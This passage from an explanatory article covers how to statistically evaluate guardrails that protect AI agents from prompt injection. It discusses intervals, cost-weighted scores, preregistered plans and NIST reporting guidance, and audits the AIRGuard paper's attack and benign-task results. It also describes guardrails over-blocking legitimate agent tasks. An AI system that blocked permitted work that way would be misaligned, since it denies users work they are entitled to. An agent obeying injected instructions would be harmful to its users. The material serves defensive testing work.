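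To claim that two guardrails are practically equal, the tester has to show that the whole interval for the difference lies between −3 and +3 points, or within the team's own margin. An interval that includes zero doesn't by itself show this. The interval for A and B, for example, includes both zero and a ten-point advantage for B.

Overlap between the two guardrails' separate intervals is even weaker evidence that their block rates are equal. Suppose two guardrails, tested on independent samples, each have a margin of error of five points. A difference in block rates is statistically significant once it exceeds about seven points, but the intervals overlap until it exceeds ten. Independent errors partly cancel, so the margin for the difference is √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points, not 5 + 5 = 10. Testing both guardrails on the same attacks usually reduces the margin further.

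### One score or a table of trade-offs

Some reports combine several results into one score. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) compares guardrails that moderate language models, including one from the researchers' own company, Enkrypt AI. Its main measure is weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for harmful and benign items, weighted by the number of items in each group. The researchers chose this measure because benign requests are more common in practice and excessive filtering makes a product less useful. They report latency separately.

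Weighted F1 weights each class by its share of the test set rather than by how serious the mistakes are. If each stopped attack counts as a correct flag, A scores 0.944 and B scores 0.957. With only 300 benign tasks and the same false-positive rates, the same guardrails would score 0.894 and 0.920. Weighted F1 also doesn't include B's extra ten seconds.

A score based on costs is more useful. If an hour of waiting costs $30 and one task in 1,000 contains an injection, B is worth its delay when a missed attack costs more than about $1,720 on average. That threshold falls to about $820 if B's true advantage is at the upper limit of its interval. At the lower limit, B isn't worth its delay however much a missed attack costs.

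Someone has to trade off block rate, delay and overhead anyway, and combining them into one score requires the team to state its priorities. A score also makes it easier to rank dozens of configurations than a table does. However, another team that weighs a leaked document differently can reuse the separate results but not the combined score. A table also shows which results are uncertain.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a related argument about agents. It responds to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models. Two agents can have the same accuracy even if one always fails the same tasks, so that its developers can fix those failures, and the other fails different tasks on each run. An average also counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted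 production database as equal failures.

A good compromise is to publish the table first, then a cost-based score with its weights and the weight values at which the ranking changes. The score also needs a confidence interval. In its report on the ARIA pilot evaluation, NIST says it intends to explore weights for its indicators and ways to carry measurement uncertainty through its calculations.

### Fixing the rules before seeing the results

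A tester could make either A or B look better by choosing how to analyze the results. Which guardrail has the shorter average delay depends on the horizon. B's advantage in blocking is statistically significant only if clustering is ignored, and the rule for failed episodes could change a block rate by as much as the difference between A's and B's rates.

A tester who tries three false-positive budgets and two rules for exclusions has six versions of the block-rate comparison and, with three horizons as well, 18 versions of the delay comparison. If the tester reports the most favourable of these 24 comparisons, its 95% confidence interval doesn't have 95% coverage, because the comparison wasn't chosen in advance.

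The plan can be short. For the invented comparison, it could read:

- **Primary measure:** the difference in block rate over 300 attack episodes, with a 95% interval from resampling whole tasks.
- **False-positive budget:** 1% of benign tasks, with thresholds set on the calibration tasks and then frozen.
- **Delay:** the restricted mean number of steps from exposure to mitigation, with a horizon of ten steps.
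- **Exclusions:** only episodes in which the test equipment failed, removed for both guardrails if a rerun also fails.
- **Decision:** adopt B if the lower limit of the interval is above zero, and otherwise adopt A.

Under this plan, the team adopts guardrail A. A team that cared less about waiting could instead have planned to adopt B unless it proved inferior.

Testers may have to change their plan to repair a broken tool or a faulty scoring rule. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring. If they later refine the protocol, they should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. The guidance covers automated tests of language models but not safeguard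 testing, though this advice applies equally well to guardrails.

### What NIST asks evaluators to disclose

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to benchmark evaluations. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the guide's voluntary practices cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running tests, and analyzing and reporting results.

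Princeton's comment describes the draft's reporting practices in more detail. Evaluators should:

- document the settings of the test protocol;
- quantify the uncertainty from random model outputs and from the choice of test items;
- share details of the evaluation, and consider publishing results for each item as well as averages;
- qualify their claims.

The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. For a guardrail test, transcripts would let readers check whether a block came before the harm. The Princeton University researchers want evaluators to also report how much results vary between runs of the same task, the worst outcomes, and the severity of failures. They ran each task five times in their own research.

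NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces NIST AI 800-3, which distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of population accuracy have wider intervals because they include the uncertainty from choosing the questions, so two models can differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the population. NIST asks evaluators to state which accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their statistical model and its assumptions.

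The same distinction applies to A and B. B stopped 15 more of the 300 attacks in this test. The interval from −0.5 to 10.5 points estimates B's block rate minus A's on new tasks of the same kind, which is usually what a team choosing a guardrail wants to know.

The NIST draft *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) defines a model as its architecture and parameters, which excludes guardrail classifiers that screen the model's output. Testers therefore have to add the false-positive budget, mitigation delay and overhead to their reports themselves.

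### A checklist applied to AIRGuard

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks whether the user's task authorises each action an agent proposes. The paper compares it with two other defences, ARGUS and MELON, using four models and two benchmarks, AgentTrap (91 attacks and 50 benign tasks) and DTAP-150 (100 attacks and 50 benign tasks).

| Question for a published claim | Answer for AIRGuard |
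|---|---|
| What does the main rate count? | Successful attacks, not blocked ones |
| Do indirect injections have their own result? | No, DTAP-150 combines 50 indirect and 50 direct attacks |
| Is there a baseline without a guardrail? | Yes, for all four models |
| Do the guardrails have equal false-positive rates? | No |
| Do the rates and differences have intervals? | No |
| Did attackers adapt to the guardrail? | No such test reported |
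| Does the report give mitigation delay, including misses? | No |
| Does it give the time and cost added to benign tasks? | No |
| Did the testers fix measures and exclusions in advance? | No plan reported |
| Are the guardrail and the test independent? | Partly: four of AIRGuard's five authors also co-wrote AgentTrap |

The paper gives strong evidence that AIRGuard reduces successful attacks. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on AgentTrap, successful attacks fell from 33 of 91 to 5 of 91, and the Wilson intervals (27% to 47% and 2% to 12%) do not overlap. But five attacks also succeeded against ARGUS. AIRGuard's lead over ARGUS is clearer with GPT-5.3-codex, where 9 attacks succeeded against AIRGuard and 23 against ARGUS.

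On DTAP-150, Qin and colleagues place AIRGuard in the best tier for attack success on three of four models. It ties with ARGUS on one of those models and leads by a single attack on each of the other two.

AIRGuard's advantage on benign work is larger. With Claude Haiku 4.5 on DTAP-150, the agent completed 76% of benign tasks under AIRGuard and 52% under ARGUS. If we treat the results as independent samples of 50 tasks each, the 95% interval for the difference is about 5 to 41 points. The agent completed 94% without a guardrail, so AIRGuard still substantially reduces benign task completion.

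The paper's "over-defence" rate is a poor substitute for a false-positive rate. It relies on a language model to judge whether the agent clearly refused a legitimate task or mistook it for an attack. With GPT-5.4-mini, ARGUS lowered the share of completed benign tasks from 86% to 60%, yet its over-defence rate was 0%, so the judge evidently missed most of the disruption.

Some denominators are also unclear. AIRGuard's completion rate with GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150 is 75.0%, which would be 37.5 of 50 tasks. The researchers may have excluded some tasks or given partial credit, but they don't explain the figure.

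The case studies also raise doubts about the scoring. In one AgentTrap case, ARGUS's agent refused the injected instructions and called no tools, but the record still has the label used elsewhere for successful attacks. In the same case, AIRGuard denied access to a file of vendors, which disrupted the agent's work, and received credit for stopping the attack. That looks more like a lucky false alarm than recognition of an attack.

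A team choosing between AIRGuard and ARGUS to protect against indirect injections would need their results on DTAP-150's 50 indirect attacks, measured when both guardrails interrupt the same share of benign tasks. It would also need the time each guardrail adds per task.
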